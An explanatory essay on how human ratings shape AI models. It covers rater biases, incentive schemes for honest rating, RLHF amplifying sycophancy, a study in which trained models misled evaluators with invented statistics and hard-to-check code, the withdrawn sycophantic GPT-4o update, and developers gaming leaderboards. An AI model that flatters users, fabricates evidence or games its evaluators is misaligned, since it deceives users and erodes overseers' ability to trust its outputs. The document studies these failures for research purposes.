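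The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer in the cautious ones. Overall quality scores correlated with how assertive an answer seemed, at 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the high scores, because good answers may also sound more assured. The comparison of missed errors is stronger evidence, though it relies on the researchers' own marking. The models were also much weaker than current ones.

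In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) kept the model's answer to each question the same and varied the explanation that came with it. Participants read the explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was right. They gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer, even though the extra text didn't make the answer more accurate.

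*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found weaker effects. The study used a language model to rewrite answers so that the two versions differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. On average, the version with more of the feature did slightly worse, and the flattering version won only about half the time. Raters liked lists more. Reward models strongly preferred them, and the majority of raters agreed with the models in about 85% of pairs.

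A similar preference appears in ordinary rating data. When only one of two answers was structured, for example as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. But *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French site where visitors compare models, explains that such figures are ambiguous. Raters might prefer the formatting itself, or better models might format more. The same ambiguity affects attempts to correct public rankings for style. Only an experiment that holds the content fixed can separate the two explanations. Bharadwaj and colleagues come close to that experiment, though a model that rewrites an answer may also change its content a little.

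Several studies suggest that people rate an AI model more highly when it agrees with them. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

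In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model four sets of instructions and tested each version on factual questions while a simulated user pressed it to change its answers. The version that put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for the most agreeable version. About 400 people then each used one of the four versions to discuss policies such as a four-day working week or to get feedback on emails they had written. These users found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

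However, the agreeable versions didn't score significantly higher than the ordinary model. Users seem to have disliked being contradicted more than they enjoyed extra praise. They never saw the factual tests, and their final emails were about equally good whichever version they used. The study therefore shows that users didn't give higher ratings for a kind of accuracy they had little chance to observe, not that they knowingly chose wrong answers over right ones.

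People can agree with wrong answers more often than right ones. Participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) who saw an AI model's answer without explanations or sources agreed with it 67.2% of the time when it was right and 78.2% when it was wrong. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right, so the wrong answer was often the one that people would have given themselves. They don't expect the same result on ordinary questions.

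In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) found that accuracy affected people's trust in chatbots' medical advice much more than tone did. They showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and a child's high fever. Participants trusted the inaccurate answers about two points less on a seven-point scale, while a confident tone made little difference. Still, between 11% and 36% of participants judged each inaccurate answer to be accurate.

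This result is more encouraging than that of the HealthTap experiment, in which lay readers couldn't tell weak answers from doctors' answers. One possible reason is that the researchers here had asked an AI tool to produce the inaccurate answers, and deliberate errors may be easier to spot than unintended ones. The researchers also labelled the answers' accuracy themselves without consulting a clinician, and they didn't vary accuracy and tone independently.

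### Do experts avoid the shortcuts?

The first 102 raters on SciArena had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. In *Search Arena* (2025), by contrast, members of the public compare AI models that search the web. Both studies fitted a formula to estimate how much each feature of an answer contributes to winning a vote.

| Feature of the answer | Public raters | Scientists |
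|---|---|---|
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Citations that don't support the claim | 0.27 | −0.154 |
| Greater length | 0.33 | 0.141 |

Public raters rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones, whereas the scientists penalised citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim. The public figure covers only irrelevant citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reanalysed the SciArena votes, separating the number of citations from their variety. It found that scientists preferred fewer but more varied citations, and that length had no significant effect.

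Expertise probably explains part of the difference, since a chemist is more likely than a lay person to notice that a cited paper is about something else. But SciArena also converts all its answers to a standard format, which limits how much presentation can affect ratings, and scientists ask different questions from the public. Neither study randomly assigned the same answers to experts and lay people.

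Asking raters for their reasons doesn't reliably reveal the shortcuts they take. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) classified the explanations that Nvidia's raters wrote and found that only 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned anything like agreement with the user. The researchers took this as a sign that their guidance to focus on substance had worked. It may have, but raters who know they are supposed to judge substance will also explain their choices in terms of substance, whatever swayed them.

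In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants judged a human's and an AI model's comments on the same texts sentence by sentence, and agreed with both about equally. When they had to pick one overall, 43.9% chose the AI model's comments and 23.4% the human's. The researchers think the AI model's comments may have seemed more coherent or better formatted. A model trained on overall choices like these could learn to exploit that preference.

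### Raters have scores of their own

Raters, like models and their developers, are scored and can game the system. Companies use raters' scores to decide who gets paid and who gets more work.

The simplest way to rate under loose guidelines is to work fast. For *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), researchers paid crowdworkers $0.01 per comparison and asked them to balance an answer's helpfulness against its length. The graduates in the instruction-following study earned $16 an hour. A crowdworker would have to make 1,600 comparisons an hour, or one every 2.25 seconds, to earn as much.

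Better-paid raters are also under time pressure. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the newspaper's report, in which a contractor who rates Google's AI products described having to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. That is enough time to check one or two facts but not ten references. TechTwisted's *Google Contractors Required to Rate Gemini AI Responses Beyond Their Expertise*, which cites messages seen by TechCrunch, says that contractors could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. A rater who can neither skip a question about heart drugs nor look up the answer in time can judge the response by little except how it sounds. These reports don't show how the pressure affects accuracy.

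Companies and researchers try to catch careless raters by comparing their judgments with other people's. Nvidia's contractor had at least two people review every rating for HelpSteer2. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a flexible cut-off of 75%. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) admitted only people who had picked the majority's choice on at least four of five trial items. Agreement with the majority was a sensible test for that study, which measured which of two texts sounded more confident to most people, but it makes less sense when raters judge whether an answer is true.

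Suppose a nurse rates the two answers about the cough. The nurse prefers A, which is short and correct, but expects 70% of other raters to choose B, which is long and wrong. If the company pays a ten-cent bonus for matching another rater chosen at random, reporting A earns 3 cents on average and reporting B earns 7. If the company instead compares the nurse with the majority of three other raters, B matches about 78% of the time. In both cases the nurse earns more by reporting B, even though the company hired the nurse for the medical knowledge that favors A.

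This is the yes-man problem again, with other raters in place of the manager. Karin Klein hedged her scores for SAT essays in response to a similar incentive. If 70% of raters honestly prefer B and 30% prefer A, two raters chosen at random agree 58% of the time. If the 30% start reporting B too, agreement rises to 100% even though the ratings are less honest, and the company may conclude that its guidelines have improved.

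Test items with known ("gold") answers avoid this problem if the answers are right and raters can't recognise the test items. But researchers often choose easy items. The instruction-following study admitted people who got at least nine out of ten right on pairs that were easy to tell apart. This keeps out people who click at random, who would pass only about 1% of the time, but not people who trust confident answers. Hosking and colleagues sometimes included an answer to a different question, and raters scored it lower over 97% of the time. Yet crowdworkers recruited in much the same way still missed factual errors in confident answers.

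A rater can also have a chatbot do the work. Nvidia's contractors took several measures to prevent this, which suggests they thought it a real risk, though it doesn't show how common it is. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied what happens when raters are openly given AI suggestions. They had 410 people label texts that had several plausible answers, and showed some of the participants an AI model's suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and people adopted them so often that the overall distribution of labels changed.

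A rater who secretly copies a chatbot's verdict without reading the answers would save much more time than these participants did. If many raters consult the same chatbot, they will agree with one another, pass any check against the majority, and share the chatbot's errors. The developer would then be paying human raters for a model's judgements.

### Paying for honest opinions

Economists have looked for ways to reward honest opinions when nobody can check the truth. In 2004 Dražen Prelec proposed a method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each rater chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the other raters will choose each one. The method then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than raters predicted. If a share x of raters choose an answer and the average prediction was y, everyone who chose it scores

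ln(x / y),

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 40% choose A and everyone predicted 25%. Raters who chose A score ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and raters who chose B score ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. A is still the minority choice, but it earns more. A separate score rewards accurate predictions, so that raters have a reason to make them honestly.

The method works because people treat their own opinions as evidence of what others think. Suppose raters initially think there is a one-in-three chance that 40% of them prefer A, and a two-in-three chance that only 20% do. Someone who prefers A takes this as evidence for the higher figure and now considers the two possibilities equally likely. They therefore expect 30% of raters to choose A and 70% to choose B, just as the nurse did. Those who prefer B expect only about 25% to choose A, so the nurse has reason to think that most people underestimate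 A's popularity.

| If everyone else is honest | Score for reporting A | Score for reporting B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of raters prefer A | 0.39 | −0.19 |
| 20% of raters prefer A | −0.27 | 0.08 |
| Average for a rater who prefers A | 0.06 | −0.05 |

The nurse now does best by reporting A, and a rater who prefers B does best by reporting B, although the company still doesn't know which answer is right.

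Prelec's proof that honesty is the best strategy depends on assumptions that rating projects often break. It assumes that all raters start with the same beliefs about how popular each answer is likely to be, that everyone with the same opinion draws the same conclusion from it, and that there is a very large number of raters. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies Prelec's method to training language models, cites an example in which honesty is no longer the best strategy with three raters. Many AI datasets have only three to five raters per answer.

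The same paper describes two situations in which the reward for honesty shrinks towards zero. In the first, raters already know how popular each answer is. If people who have rated thousands of pairs all know that long answers win 70% of the time, the nurse's own opinion adds almost nothing to that estimate, and A is no longer likely to be surprisingly common. In the second, raters give the same answer for different reasons, as raters of AI outputs often do. Separately, a rater who predicts that nobody will choose A gets an infinitely bad score if anybody does, so a practical version has to prevent predictions of exactly 0% or 100%.

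Pay is another difficulty. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) that methods of this kind usually assume raters care only about their average score. That fits a rater whose pay rises steadily with the score, but a rater who will lose access to work if their approval rate falls below 95% may prefer a safe report to one that scores better on average.

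Raters may also settle together on a strategy other than honesty. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes this problem in peer prediction, a related method that pays raters according to how well their reports predict one another's. Honesty is stable because nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. But other arrangements are also stable, and some pay at least as well even though the reports carry no information. Some newer methods reduce this problem. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models, and proves that in its version no other stable arrangement pays participants more than honesty does.

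Even if all this worked, it would reward raters for reporting what they believe, whether or not it is right. A rater who sincerely thinks the long answer about the cough is better would do best by saying so. The nurse would no longer hide a correct opinion, but errors that most raters share would remain, and nobody would have a reason to take ten minutes to check an answer when they could honestly report a first impression.

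## AI models trained to win human approval

A rater's first impression affects the model's later answers as well as the score, because developers train the model on the scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes whatever scored well more likely, including answers that scored well by mistake, and the model isn't given the rating guidelines or the raters' reasons.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a formula for where this process ends up if training works perfectly:

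new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr),

where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. In the earlier example, raters chose the long, wrong answer about the baby's cough three times in four, which gave it a reward ln 3 higher than the short, correct one. Each unit of β therefore triples the odds of the wrong answer. Suppose the model starts by writing it 20% of the time and the correct one 80% of the time.

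| Strength of training (β) | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 43% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 4 | 95% |

Raters chose the correct answer a quarter of the time throughout, but with enough training the model almost stops giving it. Training mostly amplifies mistakes that the model already makes fairly often. A model that wrote the wrong answer only once in a thousand times before training would still write it less than 1% of the time at β = 2.

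### The first direct test

Earlier researchers had shown that models could exploit a reward model, or could mislead people when told to. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model for approval makes people worse at spotting its errors, even though nobody intends that effect. They used two tasks where they could establish the right answer independently.

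In the reading task, the model got two possible answers to a question about a long passage, and had to choose one and argue for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Groups of three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answers. In the programming task, the model had to write a program to solve an algorithmic problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

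Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, using a different reward model each time. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on the same kind of answers and arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so the researchers watched how evaluators checked programs. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests in the official set.

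They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers to the reading questions. These evaluators could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, so they had no reason to guess what other raters would say. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

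| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became hardly any more correct. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which problems the model failed. Under the task-specific reward, evaluators judging the trained model's reading answers did worse than chance.

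Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the reading evaluators under the two rewards, and for nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible people didn't cause the result. With so few programmers, though, their increase was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

The evaluators' comments and the outputs suggest how the models won approval. Before training, the reading model invented evidence that was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it stuck to one answer and supported it with invented but plausible statistics, selected passages or subtly faulty reasoning about causes. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, which made errors harder to find by reading. It also avoided the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. One evaluator declared complete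 confidence in a program after it passed the four tests the evaluator ran, but it passed only 26.8% of the official tests.

By the functional definition this is gaming, because the scores rose much more than correctness did.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness (choosing the right answer or passing all the official tests). Evaluators then judged a sample of 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness improved, and false positives rose much less than under the original rewards. The reading model's arguments became unconvincing because it wasn't rewarded for explaining its answers well, and evaluators often said they weren't sure. The programmers' confidence became a better guide to whether a program worked. Since the training method was the same, this suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the harm.

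### How far the result generalises

These models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and current ones are far more capable. That could reduce the problem, because a model that is usually right has fewer wrong answers to defend. But a more capable model can write a more convincing defence when it is wrong. The time limits were tight, although many paid raters work under similar ones, and Wen and colleagues didn't test longer limits.

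The programming reward looks more contrived, since the researchers built weak checking into it, but they confirmed that it resembled how people judge programs. The reward correlated with an evaluator's verdict at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63) and higher than that between verdicts and true correctness (0.49). The model also passed tests that the evaluators invented afterwards, so it had learned more than how to pass two specific tests. Still, a developer that can run 34 tests has little reason to reward a model for passing two.

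The reading experiments had a more serious problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens during training. About 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, according to a language model they used to check. The reward models did not receive the passages. The reading model could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it, so arguing more persuasively was the surest way to a higher score. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

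They then retrained with the general reward, giving both models the full passages and using a newer language model that could reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer set-up but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that the full text made most of the difference. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the decline seen with the older model had depended on more than the shortened passages.

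In a reply included in a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that training software often cuts long texts, and that they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. That is a fair description of a lay rater judging medical advice, but a poor one of a developer training a model to answer questions about a document, because the developer would normally let the model read it.

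Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, and their objection doesn't change the finding that evaluators, who had the passages, accepted more wrong answers after the model's training. It does change the explanation. The reading experiments show what approval training does when the reward can't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, but they provide little evidence of how often that happens in ordinary RLHF. The critique weakens the programming result less. The code for that experiment cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

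*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that approval and misleading language rose together after RLHF. More than 80% of a model's responses got top marks from evaluators, a 48% increase. On Marketplace, one of the study's tests, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and literally true statements that mislead. These results don't show whether people became worse at catching errors.

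### Why preference data favour agreement

A model can also win approval through sycophancy, by agreeing with the user as a yes-man would. This doesn't require a clever argument, because the user has already supplied the conclusion.

Shapira and colleagues describe two ways in which ratings come to favour answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. A rater may prefer the more supportive answer without sharing the belief, or may share it and so think the agreeing answer is correct. The researchers expect the second problem to be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did and as ChatGPT's users do when they click thumbs-up. They didn't test this conjecture.

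A model can become sycophantic even if raters favour agreement only slightly. Suppose a parent believes that a baby without a fever never needs a doctor. The model has one possible answer that corrects the parent and ten that agree. Nine of the agreeing answers are gently worded, and 60% of raters prefer each of them to the correction. The tenth is openly reckless, and 99% of raters prefer the correction to it. If the correction's reward is set at 0, each of the nine has a reward of about +0.41 and the tenth has a reward of −4.60. The average for agreeing answers is −0.09, so the reward model seems to favour the correction.

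But training drops the reckless answer and makes the other nine more common. If half of the model's answers agreed with the parent before training, spread evenly over the ten, training raises that share to 57% at β = 1 and 67% at β = 2. A developer who looked only at average rewards would expect it to fall.

To measure how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the correcting responses had the higher average on the rest.

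The researchers then had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. A reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy on average while increasing it on particular questions, perhaps those where the misconception is widespread.

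Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.30 at β = 1 would bring the share of agreeing answers back to 50%. The penalty is easy to calculate, but the developer has to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect agreement with them, even when it is only implied. Shapira and colleagues prove that the penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing an increase in sycophancy, but they didn't train a model with it.

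### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to the company, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

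OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account from 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside changes to memory and to how recent the model's information was. Each change had looked useful separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable responses.

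OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and in a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

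The user trial was very unlikely to catch the problem. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it judged the model partly by the same kind of feedback that had just become a training target. Washington's schools could compare lesson scores with pupils' test results, but OpenAI had no comparable measure that would fall if users were getting worse advice.

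This is the best-documented case of approval training going wrong in a widely used product, but it wasn't an experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its findings an early assessment, and didn't publish figures for how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

### Do users prefer sycophantic answers?

Controlled studies can separate sycophancy from other changes, but their results depend heavily on which model the sycophantic one is compared with. The version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* published in *Science* in March 2026 reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that didn't automatically take their side. Those who got the sycophantic model trusted it more, were about 25% more convinced that they had been right, and were about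 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with one instructed to be more sycophantic. Its 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Even the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported what the participant was inclined to do, and the more sycophantic chatbot was 59 points more likely. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.

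| Study | More sycophantic model compared with | How people rated the more sycophantic model |
|---|---|---|
| *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* | One that didn't automatically take the user's side | Higher quality, more trusted |
| Naveed and Fain | One told to put accuracy first | More respectful, more satisfying |
| Naveed and Fain | The ordinary model | No significant difference |
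| Conlon and Schwardmann | The ordinary model | Less useful, less enjoyable |

One explanation that fits all four rows is that people like some agreement but tire of more, and that ordinary models, after years of training on approval, are already near the level people like best. If so, further training on user ratings will keep models near that level rather than make them ever more flattering, though that much agreement may still make them less accurate. The favourable trial of the GPT-4o update fits this explanation less well, although its users may have liked the other improvements.

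The studies also measured different things. Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people disliked the accurate model for disagreeing with them or for disagreeing coldly. The *Science* study varied warmth separately in one experiment and found that it didn't change how much sycophancy affected people's judgement of who was right.

Sycophantic advice can still be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for participants' initial leanings than against them, yet people who used it ended up less attached to those leanings than people who decided alone. They were also more accurate on tasks with a right answer. The chatbot's advice apparently still included points they hadn't considered. A more sycophantic version left choices about as polarised as having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the results, and 82% expected AI advice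 to make people's choices more extreme.

OpenAI promised in May 2025 to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. A single score would be hard to interpret, because researchers' tests can rank the same models differently. Naveed and Fain ran several of these tests on GPT-5.4-mini, with and without instructions to be very agreeable.

| Test | Ordinary model | Told to be very agreeable |
|---|---|---|
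| Agrees with the user's stated opinion on a set of survey questions (50% is neutral) | 71.7% | 89.5% |
| Takes the user's side in a conflict, whichever side the user is on | 24.6% | 62.7% |
| Gives work more positive feedback when the user says they like it (ties excluded) | 94.7% | 90.4% |

On the last test, the ordinary model was slightly more sycophantic than the one told to agree. A developer could truthfully report a large improvement on one of these tests while the model did worse on another. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only first replies to questions about economic decisions, and a single update can quickly change a model, as happened with GPT-4o.

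### Helping human raters

If models learn to exploit raters' weaknesses, developers could try giving raters more time. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators on the reading task used all three minutes whichever model they were judging. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes. An 18-second difference is far too small to show what effect an hour would have.

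The people whose ratings trained the task-specific reward model for reading had no time limit, but they couldn't read the whole passage, and the reward model was given none of it. False positives rose by 24.1 points with this reward model and by 23.5 with the general one, whose raters were ordinary website visitors, so the extra time seems to have given no protection. Accuracy improved greatly when Chandna and colleagues gave both the language model and the reward model the full text. Time helps only if raters have something to check answers against, and the language model benefits only if the reward model has it too.

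Expertise helps raters, but they can still be misled. Wen and colleagues dropped ten of their first 45 reading evaluators and ten of their first 20 programmers for poor accuracy, carelessness or cheating, yet those who remained still accepted more wrong outputs after the model was trained. The researchers didn't compare these evaluators with more skilled ones. Subject knowledge can help raters spot flaws, as when scientists on SciArena marked answers down for irrelevant citations. OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was wrong when ordinary users didn't, but this made no difference because the company gave more weight to the users' reactions. It has since said it will block a release over such concerns even when user trials look good.

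AI tools could make checking easier. A tool might point out that an answer tells parents a baby without a fever never needs a doctor, and a rater could look up that claim in a minute. For programs, a tool could suggest better tests. The program that passed all four of its evaluator's tests passed only 26.8% of the official ones. The evaluator could have caught the fault without many more tests if the tests had been less predictable, since four chosen at random from the official set would have had only about a 0.5% chance of missing it.

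Wen and colleagues list several methods of this kind, including critiques, generated tests, debates between models and splitting a task into smaller parts. They note that researchers had seldom tried them on errors subtle enough to mislead people. A model that writes critiques can also learn to please raters, for example by reporting impressive-sounding faults that don't exist. Developers can't count on catching misleading answers by examining a model's internal activity either. One such method almost perfectly detected a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' programming model.

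To reduce sycophancy, a developer could have someone other than the user rate the conversation. That person has less reason to enjoy the flattery, just as the Chinese graduates' colleagues had no reason to be charmed by favours done for the evaluator. But this may not be enough, because raters told to put themselves in the user's place might still be swayed. In two of the experiments in the *Science* study, participants who only imagined being the person in the conflict also judged that person to be more in the right after reading a sycophantic reply.

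Developers could also ask for the rating later. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered a trial in which each person answers 30 multiple-choice questions and sees an AI model's answer to each. The researchers randomize whether the AI model is right and, separately, whether it agrees with the person. People rate its answers both before and after learning the truth. If agreeable but wrong answers lose their advantage in the second rating, developers would have a reason to delay ratings until the outcome is known, in cases where there is one. A parent could rate the advice about the cough a week later, when the baby has either recovered or needed a doctor.

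## Developers competing on public preference rankings

Visitors to the best-known public ranking of AI models vote as soon as they have read two answers, before they could find out how any advice turned out. The company that built the model is the one being scored. It has more freedom than an employee facing a review because it can try out several models in private and choose which to enter.

### How votes become a ranking

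Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the ranking in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena, and in early 2026 it took its present name, Arena. Visitors write the prompts themselves and can declare a tie between the two unnamed models. Counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which sports statisticians also use. It is the formula that developers use to fit reward models, rescaled so that every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A lead of d points therefore gives a win probability of

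1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A model with a score of 1500 should beat one with 1400 about 64% of the time, but a model with a 10-point lead should win only 51.4% of the time.

### Tuning for voters

A company can win votes by making its model write in the long, confident style that raters tend to reward. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Its announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, gave an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". According to AI News, Meta said it had optimised this version for "conversationality". The downloadable version was different, and when Arena tested it, it scored below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

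Arena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', and often used emoticons. It quotes an Arena statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental, but hadn't said that the results didn't apply to the downloadable model.

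Advertising one model with another's score misled customers. Whether the tuning itself was gaming depends on what the score represents. If it represents how much people enjoy chatting with a model, some of the gain may have been real. But many customers use the ranking to judge which model is best overall, and emoticons don't make an answer more accurate. The two versions may also have differed in ways other than style, so the fall in score may not be due to style alone.

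### Testing many variants and publishing the best

A company can also rise in the rankings by luck if it tests enough variants. Suppose it privately tests ten equally good variants, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, roughly what 1,000 votes would give. (When two models are closely matched, the standard error is about 347/√n points for n votes.) The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so if the company publishes only its best score, that score will be about 15 points too high on average.

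| Equally good variants tested | Average error in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | +6 |
| 10 | +15 |
| 27 | +20 |
| 50 | +22 |

If a rival enters a single model that is truly 10 points better than each of the company's ten variants, the company's published score will still be higher than the rival's about two times in three.

This kind of luck fades as new votes arrive. If the published model collects 3,000 votes on top of its original 1,000, the average error falls from 15 points to about 4.

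Outsiders can't easily correct for the luck, because they don't know how many variants a company tried or how alike they were. Yang and Chen studied this problem in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), mainly on tests with fixed questions. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong on these tests, so they are lucky or unlucky together. In the paper's illustrations, 27 such variants require the same allowance for luck as 5 to 19 independent ones. On Arena, different people with different prompts judge each variant, so the luck is probably closer to independent.

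### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and Arena's reply

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how much private testing developers did. They combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena and had complained that its model appeared in too few battles.

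*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports 27 private model variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google in battles collected from Arena between January and March 2025. It reports none from academic labs. Arena, then called LMArena, disputed much of the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

The sharpest disagreement was over how much private testing raises scores. Singh and colleagues give two estimates from simulations, about 100 points for ten variants in a summary and about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. LMArena objected that their simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena's own simulation, based on real Arena data, gave about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The formula above gives about 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's figure is plausible if the variants are equally good.

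The larger estimates must come mostly from real differences between variants. Picking the highest score among 20 equally good variants would produce a gain of 50 points only if each score had a standard error of about 27 points, which means fewer than 200 votes per variant. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note, says that choosing among variants that really differ isn't a problem, because helping developers find their best model is part of what a benchmark is for.

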